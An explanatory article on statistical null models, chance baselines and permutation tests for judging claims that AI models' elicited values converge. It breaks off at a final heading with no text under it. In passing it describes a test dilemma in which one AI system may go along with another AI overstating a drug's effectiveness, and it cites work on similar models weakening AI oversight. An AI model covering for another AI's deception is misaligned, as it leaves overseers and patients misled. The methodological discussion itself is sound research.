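# Null models and human baselines for testing whether AI systems' values converge

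## The claim that AI values converge, and what it leaves open

Value convergence is the claim that the values elicited from different AI models are alike, or become more alike as the models grow more capable. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their elicited values are the preferences or ratings that researchers infer from their answers to choices, dilemmas or survey questions. Researchers can measure these answers without settling whether a model wants anything in the way a person does.

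The claim took its present form in February 2025, when *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported that the preferences of models from several developers became more similar as the models improved. If that is right, a user who switches to another company's model will find much the same values, and a fault in one model's values is probably present in most of the others. But a similarity score is hard to interpret by itself, since two strangers can both prefer $500,000 to $10 without their values having converged.

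### From answers to a utility vector

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices. In each prompt, they described two states of the world, labelled A and B, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only a one-letter reply. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's to a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth.

Other researchers ask models for ratings. The LessWrong post *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* covers 22 models and 173 traits, rated from 1 ("strongly opposes") to 5 ("strongly wants"). Some tests instead use dilemmas, which are stories where each option represents one or more values. In a dilemma from LitmusValues, the test that *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduces, one AI system discovers that another has overstated how well an experimental drug works. Exposing this counts as choosing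 truthfulness, while going along with it counts as choosing collaboration and the protection of terminally ill children who will die without the drug. Counting how often a model chooses each value across more than 10,000 such dilemmas shows which values it puts first. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out whichever task they picked, since people's stated preferences often differ from what they choose when the choice has consequences.

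The result depends on the question format. On a rating scale, a model can rate everything a 4. A forced choice prevents this but produces a pick even when the model has no preference. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as indifference and average over the two orders, which turns it into a 50–50 split.

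So the raw data are proportions: out of 20 answers about a pair, how many favoured x over y. To turn these into one number per outcome, the researchers fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome o as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here μ(o) is the average utility and σ²(o) is the variance, which describes how much the utility wobbles from one answer to the next. On any given draw, the outcome with the higher utility wins. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y), and x wins whenever that difference is above zero. Hence:

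P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

The left side is the probability that the respondent prefers x to y. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In an invented example, x is an apartment in New York, with μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.6, and y is a kayak, with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8. The means differ by 1.0, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1.0, so the model should pick the apartment with probability Φ(1.0), about 0.84, or about 17 times in 20. If both values of σ double and the means stay the same, the preference is unchanged but the answers are noisier, and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), about 0.69, or about 14 times in 20.

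To fit the utilities, a program starts from the observed proportions and adjusts the μ and σ of every outcome until the predicted probabilities match those proportions as closely as possible. The formula uses only differences between utilities, so the choice of zero point is arbitrary. The fitted means, listed in a fixed order, form the model's utility vector. Each number in it measures how strongly the model prefers one outcome.

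Two such vectors u and v can then receive a similarity score. Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ² )

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose one model's utilities for three outcomes are (1.5, 0, −1.5) and another's are (1, 0.5, −1.5). The sum of products is 3.75, the two lengths are 2.12 and 1.87, and the cosine is 0.94. The models disagree about the middle outcome, but the score is still close to 1 because they agree about the extremes.

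### The February 2025 experiment

The convergence result rests on preferences over 500 outcomes, collected from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. These outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. According to the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, an algorithm picked 8,965 pairs, favouring those where the fitted utilities were close or where an outcome had rarely come up, and each model answered each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This produced about 179,000 answers per model, which were used to fit 1,000 parameters.

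The researchers computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models and plotted the results as a heat map. They ordered the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, which they used to measure capability. Similarity rises toward the corner where the most capable models are compared with each other. The text gives no average similarity.

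The grid in the NeurIPS version labels 21 models from four developers: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 are on the paper's general list of models but not in the grid. The six highest scorers are three Llama 3 models, two versions of GPT-4o and one Qwen. Of the 15 possible pairs among those six, four are pairs from the same developer. Shared developers therefore do not fully explain the pattern, but the part of the grid that supports the claim covers only three model families.

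A second measure is the spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores. For each model, Mazeika and colleagues took the four others with the nearest scores, calculated the standard deviation of the group's utilities for each outcome, and averaged over outcomes. This spread falls as MMLU rises, with a correlation of −97.6%. The correlation is this strong partly because of the method. Adjacent groups of five share most of their members, so the points on the plot are far from independent, and the overlap smooths any trend. Weaker models also answer less consistently, which by itself would lower their similarity scores.

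Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from pre-training data. Language models first learn to predict text from enormous collections, and different developers' collections overlap heavily. Earlier work suggests that large models come to represent facts about the world in similar ways, and the researchers propose that models also come to evaluate things similarly. They call this a hypothesis, and no experiment in the paper varies the training data to test it.

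A rival explanation is post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model on example answers and human ratings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on in one word. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. Using openly published intermediate versions from three post-training pipelines, Parikh traced the largest step toward the common answers to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training on example answers. Naming a tree hardly expresses a value, so this bears only indirectly on whether values converge. Fine-tuning may also just sharpen a tendency the pre-trained model already had, as two other studies Parikh cites argue.

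### The comparison points in the paper

A reader who wants a yardstick for the grid will find several baselines in the paper, all of them built for something else.

The NeurIPS version includes a respondent that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. Utilities fitted to its answers predict 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. This shows that GPT-4o's answers follow an order, unlike the random answers, but it gives no baseline for how similar two respondents with ordered answers should be.

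In an appendix, the researchers use random utilities as a baseline. They draw them from a normal distribution kept between −3 and 3, and show their correlations in the last row of several heat maps. Those heat maps compare a model with itself under different conditions, such as GPT-4o asked in English and in Arabic, with typing errors, or with the options relabelled. The random row shows that high agreement across such variations is not automatic. The researchers did not include it in the grid that compares different models, where it would have been an easy baseline to exceed anyway.

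The political analysis comes closest to a human comparison. Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for 150 US policy proposals and plotted current models alongside more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, produced all the politicians' answers after instructions such as "You are Joe Biden". The models sit in a tight cluster while the simulated politicians spread out. In a related appendix, the correlations between politicians run from 0.98, for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, down to 0.13, for Sanders and Donald Trump. The spread therefore shows how one language model portrays political disagreement, which could exaggerate the real differences or blur them with the model's own leanings. Politicians are also an unrepresentative sample of people, since much of their job is to disagree in public. The citizens in the paper's "citizen assembly"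 are simulated too.

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the convergence grid with a chance level or a sample of people. The researchers do note a separate problem: the prompts never describe the starting state of the world, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might put little value on hearing that it has been. They report that this caused little distortion in practice, and they suggest that future convergence studies specify a shared starting point.

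### Newer models

The models in the grid are now well behind the frontier. Follow-ups on 2026 models repeat parts of the experiment.

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) gives recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, forced choices about people, companies and countries. A typical question is which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to a Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. Parikh summarises the dashboard as showing that models rank the world almost identically. The method notes from the Center for AI Safety contain no similarity figure between models, no chance level and no data from human respondents, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is specific to AI rather than common to any respondents who follow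 the news.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven newer models' preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the measurement method still works on newer models. The study did not compare the models with one another, but it raises doubt about calling these preferences "values". When the researchers told a model that good work would bring about an outcome it ranked highly, the result beat work done for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, whereas a plain instruction to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Convergence in elicited values may therefore be convergence in how models answer a certain type of question, and its consequences elsewhere are unclear.

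The best numbers on recent models come from Wang and colleagues, who tested 20 models from ten providers. They compared models by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. For ten types of question that a model might choose to answer, the median correlation between models was about 0.79. For occupational tasks in nine economic sectors, it was around 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs of models had correlations close to zero or slightly negative.

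The 0.79 needs careful interpretation because it is based on only ten question types, and nearly every model ranked the same one first. That type consists of artificial questions that the researchers built from what models write when they are free to write anything. Two models that both ranked it first and ordered the other nine at random would still score 0.27 on average. The models clearly agree more than that, but zero does not represent chance agreement when that type is included.

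*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample, and that the differences grew with capability. It used a survey based on moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral judgement as resting on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. This finding runs against the February 2025 result, but both could be right, because models may agree that asteroid strikes are worse than kayaks and still differ over how much loyalty matters.

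### Three claims under one word

Part of the trouble is that "convergence" covers claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that models are more alike than they would be by chance. Testing it requires a null model, which describes how the data would look, and so how much similarity to expect, if the thing claimed were absent. Parikh gives an example outside the domain of values. Models might give the same one-word answers simply because they pick common words. A simulated respondent that chose among the models' answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text would give the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average. The real figure was 63%, so word frequency cannot account for the agreement. The difficulty is deciding exactly what the null model should leave out. It is easy to reject a null model in which respondents share nothing, but much harder to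 reject one in which they share only a preference for health over illness.

Mazeika and colleagues mainly argue for a different claim, that models grow more alike as they become more capable. This claim compares weaker models with stronger ones, and its null model is that similarity is unrelated to capability. The missing chance level matters less here, because if the questions raise similarity equally for every pair of models, they cannot explain an increase with capability. The claim does require that weak and strong models are measured equally well, and that each level includes enough unrelated models that one or two families cannot produce the trend. Wang and colleagues found a variation on this pattern in their occupational tasks, where weaker models tended to resemble other weaker models and stronger models tended to resemble other stronger ones. This looks more like a change in preferences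 at some level of capability than a steady approach to a common point.

A null model cannot show that models are more alike than people are, which is probably the claim most readers take away. That claim requires a human reference distribution, which gives both the average and the spread of similarity scores among people, groups or countries that answered the same questions. Suppose two models score 0.8. If 95% of human pairs score below 0.6, the models are unusually alike. If the typical human pair also scores 0.8, the models are about as alike as two typical people, even if that score is far above chance. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues that compared models with people and found that different models' stated values were far more consistent with one another than people's were.

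Any of these claims can hold while another fails. In Parikh's census, models' answers agreed far more than word frequency predicts, and they were more concentrated than people's answers in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. But newer releases showed no overall trend toward conformity once Parikh controlled for whether a model was a large or a small version. Similarity among models could also rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 while similarity among people stayed at 0.8.

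Whether models are close to people is a separate question from whether they are close to each other. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 75 model configurations and uses dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Distance from human preferences shrank by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. Such results limit how far apart models can be, because two models that each lie within a distance d of the human average lie within 2d of each other. But agreement among models doesn't imply closeness to people, because models could agree almost perfectly on preferences that few people hold.

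## What similarity scores show when two respondents share nothing

In the simplest null model, two respondents' answers are unrelated, so knowing one respondent's answer doesn't help guess the other's. Such a pair scores zero on some similarity measures but 0.7 or 0.8 on others, and a reader who doesn't know this can mistake unrelated answers for convergence.

### Cosine similarity depends on where zero is

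If two people fill in a questionnaire by picking each rating from 1 to 5 at random, their ratings average 3. Since the picks are independent, the product of one person's rating and the other's averages 3 × 3 = 9. The square of a single rating averages (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11. Over n questions, the numerator of the cosine formula is about 9n and the denominator is about √(11n) × √(11n) = 11n. The expected cosine is therefore about 9/11, or 0.82.

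The score is high because every rating is positive, so both vectors point into the same corner of the space. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, proved that uncorrelated vectors of positive numbers always have a cosine above zero. Their result can be written with each respondent's mean m and standard deviation s:

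chance cosine = m₁m₂ / √[(m₁² + s₁²)(m₂² + s₂²)]

The cosine similarity expected by chance depends on how respondents use the scale. Two unrelated respondents who mostly give 4s, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, have an expected cosine of 0.96. If weak models spread their ratings over the whole scale and strong models stay close to 4, the cosine between unrelated models will rise from 0.82 to 0.96 with capability, which would look just like value convergence.

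The remedy is centring, which means subtracting each respondent's own mean from all of their ratings. The cosine of two centred vectors is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Two unrelated respondents have an expected Pearson correlation (r) of zero. When both respondents' ratings have the same mean and spread, Egghe and Leydesdorff's formula for converting cosine similarity to r reduces to r = (cos − c)/(1 − c), where c is the cosine expected by chance. For 1-to-5 ratings with c = 9/11, a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.45.

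Fitted utilities need even more care, because their zero point is arbitrary. The vectors (1.5, 0, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0, 1.5) describe opposite preferences and have a cosine of −1. Adding 3 to every number changes none of the predicted choices, but the cosine becomes 0.71. Mazeika and colleagues probably avoided this problem. They chose the −3 to 3 range of their random utilities to match the real ones, which suggests the real utilities average about zero. In that case, their cosines are close to Pearson correlations, and unrelated models would score near 0, not near 0.8.

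### How far chance correlations stray from zero

Even when scores average zero, individual pairs can score well above or below it. Jaffrey and Dushkoff (2020), in *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations*, considered every way of shuffling one respondent's answers against the other's. Whatever the answers are, the correlation over all these shuffles has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. Its standard deviation is therefore 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.24 for 19 items, 0.17 for 36 and 0.045 for 500.

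The same rule holds for the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i.

On a short questionnaire, chance can produce high similarity scores. With 20 models and 19 items, the most similar of the 190 pairs would typically correlate at about 0.6 even if the models' answers were unrelated. On Wang and colleagues' ten question types, chance scores average 0.27 because of the shared first place, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. A single pair at the study's median of 0.79 is therefore about two standard deviations above chance, which is good evidence, but weaker than a score of 0.79 might seem.

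### Why 500 related items are worth fewer than 500

The 1/√(n − 1) rule treats every item as independent evidence, but some items are related. The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues list include spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics, an hour on an essay about Hume, and six hours helping an author edit a novel. A model that favors intellectual work will probably rank all three highly. If an unrelated model happens to favor it too, the rule counts that single coincidence as three separate agreements. The average chance correlation is still zero, but the spread around it is wider than the rule predicts.

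The statistician Bradley Efron (2009), in *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?*, derived the size of this effect for normally distributed data. The effective number of items is:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)α²]

where α is the root-mean-square correlation between pairs of items. Take 500 outcomes that are really ten outcomes, each reworded 50 times, so that items correlate perfectly within a group and not at all across groups. The formula gives n_eff = 10, as it should. If α were only 0.1, 500 outcomes would be worth about 83, and the standard deviation of a chance correlation would rise from 0.045 to 0.11. At α = 0.2 they would be worth about 24, and the standard deviation would be 0.21. Adding more items of the same kind hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/α², which is 25 in this case.

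Efron's data were measurements of 20,426 genes in each of 44 healthy people. With α at 0.241, the genes were equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Two of the people had a correlation of 0.805 across all the genes, and he still found it hard to tell whether this was more than chance. He also proved a result for tables whose rows and columns each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In his data, this means the correlations between people have the same mean and variance as the correlations between genes, whether or not the people are independent. In a table of outcomes and models, related outcomes could likewise make unrelated models look related.

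The loss in effective sample size depends on both respondents. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* covers the similar problem of comparing two time series in which neighbouring points resemble each other. In one of its formulas, the loss depends on the product of the two series' correlations between neighbouring points. If both correlations are 0.5, 100 points are equivalent to 60 independent ones, but if either is zero, nothing is lost. By analogy, a cluster of similar outcomes reduces the effective sample size only if both models treat it as a cluster.

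### Agreement on yes and no

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two respondents give the same answer. If they say yes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their answers are unrelated, the expected agreement is:

pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models that each say yes to 80% of questions both say yes 64% of the time and both say no 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement:

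κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance. Some studies, such as *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models, report both kappa and raw agreement.

Raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance can differ widely. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models pick up the deeper values behind a person's choices or only surface preferences. On average, pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time. For two-option questions, if each model split its answers evenly between the options, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.48. If each model leaned 80% toward the same kind of answer, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.19. Models from the same developer agreed more often (76.8%) than models from different developers (72.2%). If chance agreement was the same for both groups, it cannot explain that gap, and correcting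 for it would make the gap wider.

If two models both approve of 80% of the things they are asked about, their permissiveness may be a shared value, but kappa treats the resulting agreement as chance. Kappa also requires answers that mean the same thing from one question to the next. "Yes" and "no" often do, but a researcher can swap the labels "A" and "B" in a forced choice.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for exam questions by basing the chance level on accuracy instead. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. The paper corrects for this and still finds that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, so a trend with capability can survive a chance correction. The method does not carry over directly to value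 questions because they have no answer key.

Goel and colleagues also used the probability that a model gives each option. If one model splits its probability 49–51 between two options and another splits it 51–49, they are nearly identical, but raw agreement counts them as disagreeing. It counts models at 99–1 and 51–49 as agreeing, although they differ far more.

Jensen–Shannon divergence uses these probabilities too. For two respondents who give answer i to a question with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, it is:

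JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures difference, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Its average for unrelated respondents depends on how decisive they are. Two respondents who each pick a firm yes or no at random average 0.5. If their probabilities of saying yes are instead drawn evenly from 0 to 1, they average about 0.15. A study that reported 1 − JSD as similarity would give these respondents an average of about 0.85. On that scale, two models with a near 50% chance of saying yes to every question score almost 1, although neither has expressed a preference.

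### The general correction

Kappa is one case of a correction that works for any similarity score S with a maximum of 1 and a chance level c:

corrected score = (S − c) / (1 − c)

The numerator is the similarity beyond chance, and the denominator is the most there could have been.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the sequences of tools, such as search or translation, that an agent called. Unrelated sequences often matched because they were short and there were only five tools. The researchers shuffled which sequence belonged to which task and found that the average similarity score expected by chance was about 0.56.

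Mukherjee and colleagues' main measure is retention, which is meant to show how much of an agent's behaviour carries over when the language changes. It is the similarity across languages divided by the similarity between two runs in the same language. For four large models, these similarities averaged 0.606 and 0.837, so retention was 72%, and the individual models ranged from 71% to 73%. Subtracting the chance level of 0.561 from both averages leaves 0.045 and 0.276, which lowers retention to about 16%. Mukherjee and colleagues report a range of 15–18% after this correction.

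The chance level, c, also differed between models and tasks, from 0.35 on the tasks with the longest sequences to 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks where its sequences were short. Qwen3-8B had a higher uncorrected retention than Gemma-3-4B (74% against 65%) but a lower corrected one (11% against 16%). Using a single value of c for all models would have hidden this reversal. When c is close to 1, the correction divides by a very small number, which makes it sensitive to small errors in c. At c = 0.947, an error of 0.005 in c can move a corrected score from 0.046 to −0.055.

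### What each score ignores

Even with the right chance level, two scores can disagree about the same answers, because each of them discards something.

| Score | Value for two unrelated respondents | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.82 for random 1–5 ratings, 0 if centred | Overall strength of preference |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | Overall level and strength |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | Level, strength and the size of gaps between ranks |
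| Raw agreement | 50% for even yes/no answers, 68% if both say yes 80% of the time | Strength, and how far apart two different answers are |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | The same, plus a shared lean toward one answer |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.15 for random yes-probabilities, 0.5 for random firm answers | How far apart two different answers are |

A profile's average level matters when the scale has a meaningful middle. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) points out that the Pearson correlation treats two profiles as identical if one is a shifted or stretched version of the other. Suppose one model rates four traits 5, 4, 5, 4 and another rates them 2, 1, 2, 1, on a scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly wants". The second model opposes everything the first wants, yet their correlation is 1. Utilities from forced choices have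 no meaningful level, so centring them loses no information.

Cosine similarity can also hide differences in preference strength. Utilities of (3, 0, −3) and (0.3, 0, −0.3) have a cosine of 1. But if every σ in the Thurstonian model is 1, the AI with the larger utilities picks the best outcome over the middle one 98% of the time, while the other does so only 58% of the time.

When two models share one extreme utility, the gap between it and the rest can raise their Pearson correlation far more than their Spearman correlation. Suppose both models give an asteroid strike a utility of −5, and their utilities for nine other outcomes are unrelated, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected Pearson correlation is about 0.91, nearly all of it due to the asteroid, while the expected Spearman correlation is 0.27. The Spearman correlation is the better guide to whether models share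 a broad set of values, though someone worried about how models would handle catastrophes might reasonably prefer the Pearson correlation.

Raw agreement, unweighted kappa and Jensen–Shannon divergence all ignore the order of a 1-to-5 rating scale. They treat a 4 as no closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Two models whose ratings always differ by one point have a raw agreement of zero, but their correlation can be 1.

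Personality research has the same problem. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* compared students' profiles on five broad traits at different times during college. On raw scores, 50–51% of students had changed more than chance would produce. When the researchers removed differences in level and spread, the figure fell to 35%. For profiles of ten narrower traits, removing them made little difference, so researchers need to check the effect in each data set.

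Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, tested 43 similarity measures on five sets of emotion ratings. The Pearson correlation behaved like different groups of measures in different data sets, and they recommend the Spearman correlation as more robust. When nearly everyone shares the same pattern, they also suggest subtracting each item's average across respondents, which differs from subtracting each respondent's mean. They advise researchers who are unsure which score to use to pick two very different ones and check whether the conclusion holds under both. For models' 1-to-5 ratings, these could be the Spearman correlation and the average gap between two models' ratings. Random answers would give an average correlation of 0 and an average gap of 1.6 points.

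## Permutation tests that shuffle items, models or developers

A permutation test works for any similarity score, whereas each formula for chance similarity covers one score and rests on assumptions about the answers. The researcher shuffles labels in the real data many times and checks how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. The meaning of the result depends on which labels the researcher shuffles, and this choice can reverse a conclusion.

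### The algorithm

To test whether two models order the same items in a similar way, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. Compute the similarity score between the two models' answers.
2. Leave the first model's answers alone and randomly reassign the second model's answers to the items, so that its utility for an asteroid strike might land on the kayak.
3. Recompute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled scores.
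5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, call this number b, and calculate p = (1 + b)/(K + 1).

With very few items, a researcher can list every arrangement. Suppose one model ranks four outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. Their Spearman correlation is 0.8. Of the 24 possible arrangements, four have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the first model's ranking. These are the identical ranking and the three that swap two neighbours. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 0.17, so a correlation of 0.8 on four items is weak evidence that the rankings are related. Nineteen items have about 10¹⁷ arrangements, so researchers test a random sample of them. If 12 of 999 shuffles have a correlation at least as high as the real data, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013, because the real arrangement is counted too.

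The 1 in the formula stands for the real arrangement, which is always one of the possible ones. Without it, a test could return a p-value of exactly zero, which can't happen when every possible arrangement is counted. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages omit it, and that published p-values are usually too low by about 1/K as a result. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact, including that the shuffles must all give different arrangements, none of them the original.

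The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(K + 1), which matters when a study tests many pairs. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and about ten of them would pass a 5% test by luck alone. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 190, but then no pair can pass unless K is at least about 3,800.

The test is valid if the labels are exchangeable under the null model, meaning that every arrangement would be equally likely if the two models were unrelated. Under that null, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it lands in the top 5% no more than 5% of the time. The test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It also doesn't need a formula for the chance level, because the average shuffled score estimates it. For cosine similarity between random 1-to-5 ratings, that average is 0.82.

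### What each shuffle destroys

A shuffle destroys one relationship in the data and leaves the rest intact. A low p-value is evidence for that relationship.

| Labels to shuffle | What the shuffle preserves | What a low p-value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answers across all items | Each model's mean and spread | The two models share some ordering of the items |
| One model's answers within each topic | The same, plus each topic's average | The two models share an ordering inside topics |
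| Model names within each item | The set of answers to each item | Models differ from one another in a consistent way |
| Developer names across models | Every similarity between two models | A developer's models resemble one another more than they resemble other models |
| Capability scores across models | Every similarity between two models | Similarity varies with capability |

*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of the code they write, shuffles model names among the solutions within each cell of the data and compares the spread of the models' ratings before and after the shuffle. A low p-value means that the models differ. On value data, a high p-value from the same test would fit complete convergence, but also a study with too little data to tell the models apart.

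Two ways of shuffling the same data can give a score opposite null values. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) measures how closely the emotional dimension of words in one language lines up with that in another. Shuffling which word goes with which emotion rating produces null scores around 0, so a high real score means the languages share something. If the language labels are shuffled instead, the null scores are near 1, and a low real score means the languages differ. A pair of languages can pass both tests. Two AI models could likewise be both significantly alike and significantly different, and a paper that ran only one test would report only one of these findings.

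Researchers can also replace a model's preferences with random rankings, as *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) does.

### Items that come in topics

Related items break exchangeability. In the earlier example, the 500 outcomes are really ten outcomes, each reworded 50 times. Two unrelated models have only ten separate chances to agree, so the standard deviation of their correlation is about 0.33. But a free shuffle scatters the rewordings as if they were 500 separate outcomes, so the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.045. The 5% threshold is then about 0.07, which two unrelated models will exceed around 40% of the time.

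The usual remedy is to swap answers only between items on the same topic. In this extreme case the swaps change nothing, so every shuffled score equals the real one and p is 1. This p-value is right because the data contain no evidence of agreement inside topics.

Shuffling within topics also keeps the test from counting agreement about which topics are better. Suppose half of the outcomes are pleasant, with utilities averaging +1, and half are disasters, with utilities averaging −1. The standard deviation within each half is 1, and two models agree only about which half is better. Their correlation is 0.5. A free shuffle gives scores near 0, so 0.5 looks unusually high. A shuffle within halves preserves the difference between pleasant outcomes and disasters, so the shuffled scores also average 0.5 and the models' correlation is not unusual. Testing whether models have converged on more than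 "disasters are bad" therefore requires shuffling within topics.

The same method can control for other confounders. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different neural networks represent the same words. It shuffles labels only among words of equal length, so word length cannot explain agreement above the level found in the shuffled data.

Researchers who care about agreement between topics can move each topic as a block, provided that the topics have equal numbers of items or the score uses topic averages. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) does something similar with test scenarios, giving all the items in a scenario the same relabelling. However, having few blocks limits how low p can go. Four topics have only 24 arrangements, so p can never fall below 0.04.

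### Pairs of models are not independent

Nine models form 36 pairs, and each model belongs to eight of them. One model that differs from the rest will lower eight similarity scores at once, so a test that treats the 36 scores as independent will overstate the evidence.

*Deep Value Benchmark* tested whether its models agreed more often within a developer than across developers. A test that ignored the overlap between pairs of models gave p < 0.001 for a gap of 4.6 percentage points. A regression that allowed each model its own general tendency to agree with others estimated the gap at 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.8 and p = 0.04.

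A permutation test on the same nine models could not have produced a p-value as low as 0.001 either. Five of the models come from OpenAI, two from Meta and two from Google. There are only 378 distinct ways to divide nine models into groups of those sizes, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/378, or about 0.003. Ten of the 12 same-developer pairs are OpenAI pairs, so the gap largely reflects one company's models.

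Developer labels may matter for only some values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same provider generally prioritised similar values when values conflicted, but the grouping by provider was much less clear for business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity. A test that shuffles developer labels and averages over all values could miss this difference.

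The standard way to shuffle pairwise data is the Mantel test, which compares two tables of the same objects. Here one table could hold the similarity between every two models, and the other could hold a 1 for pairs that share a developer and a 0 for other pairs. The researcher correlates the two tables across all pairs, then reorders the models in one table and recomputes the correlation. *Beyond Stemming and Lemmatization* (2012) describes how the reordering moves each row together with its matching column. An unusual model therefore remains unusual in all of its pairs, and the shuffled tables have the same dependence between pairs as the real one.

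The test works with any measure of correlation. *A Topic Model Approach to Multi-Modal Similarity* (2014) used the Spearman correlation to test different models' estimates of how similar pieces of music are. It rejected the null at the 1% level with 100 shuffles, which is about the lowest level that 100 shuffles can reach.

To test the claim that similarity rises with capability, a researcher could shuffle capability scores across models. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of −97.6% between exam scores and the spread of utilities among neighbouring models. They used overlapping groups of five models, which smooths the trend and makes large correlations fairly common by chance. If a researcher shuffled the exam scores, formed the groups again and recalculated the correlation each time, the shuffled trends would be just as smooth as the real one, so the p-value would account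 for this effect. The test would not rule out other explanations, such as noisier answers from weaker models.

### A convergence claim retested

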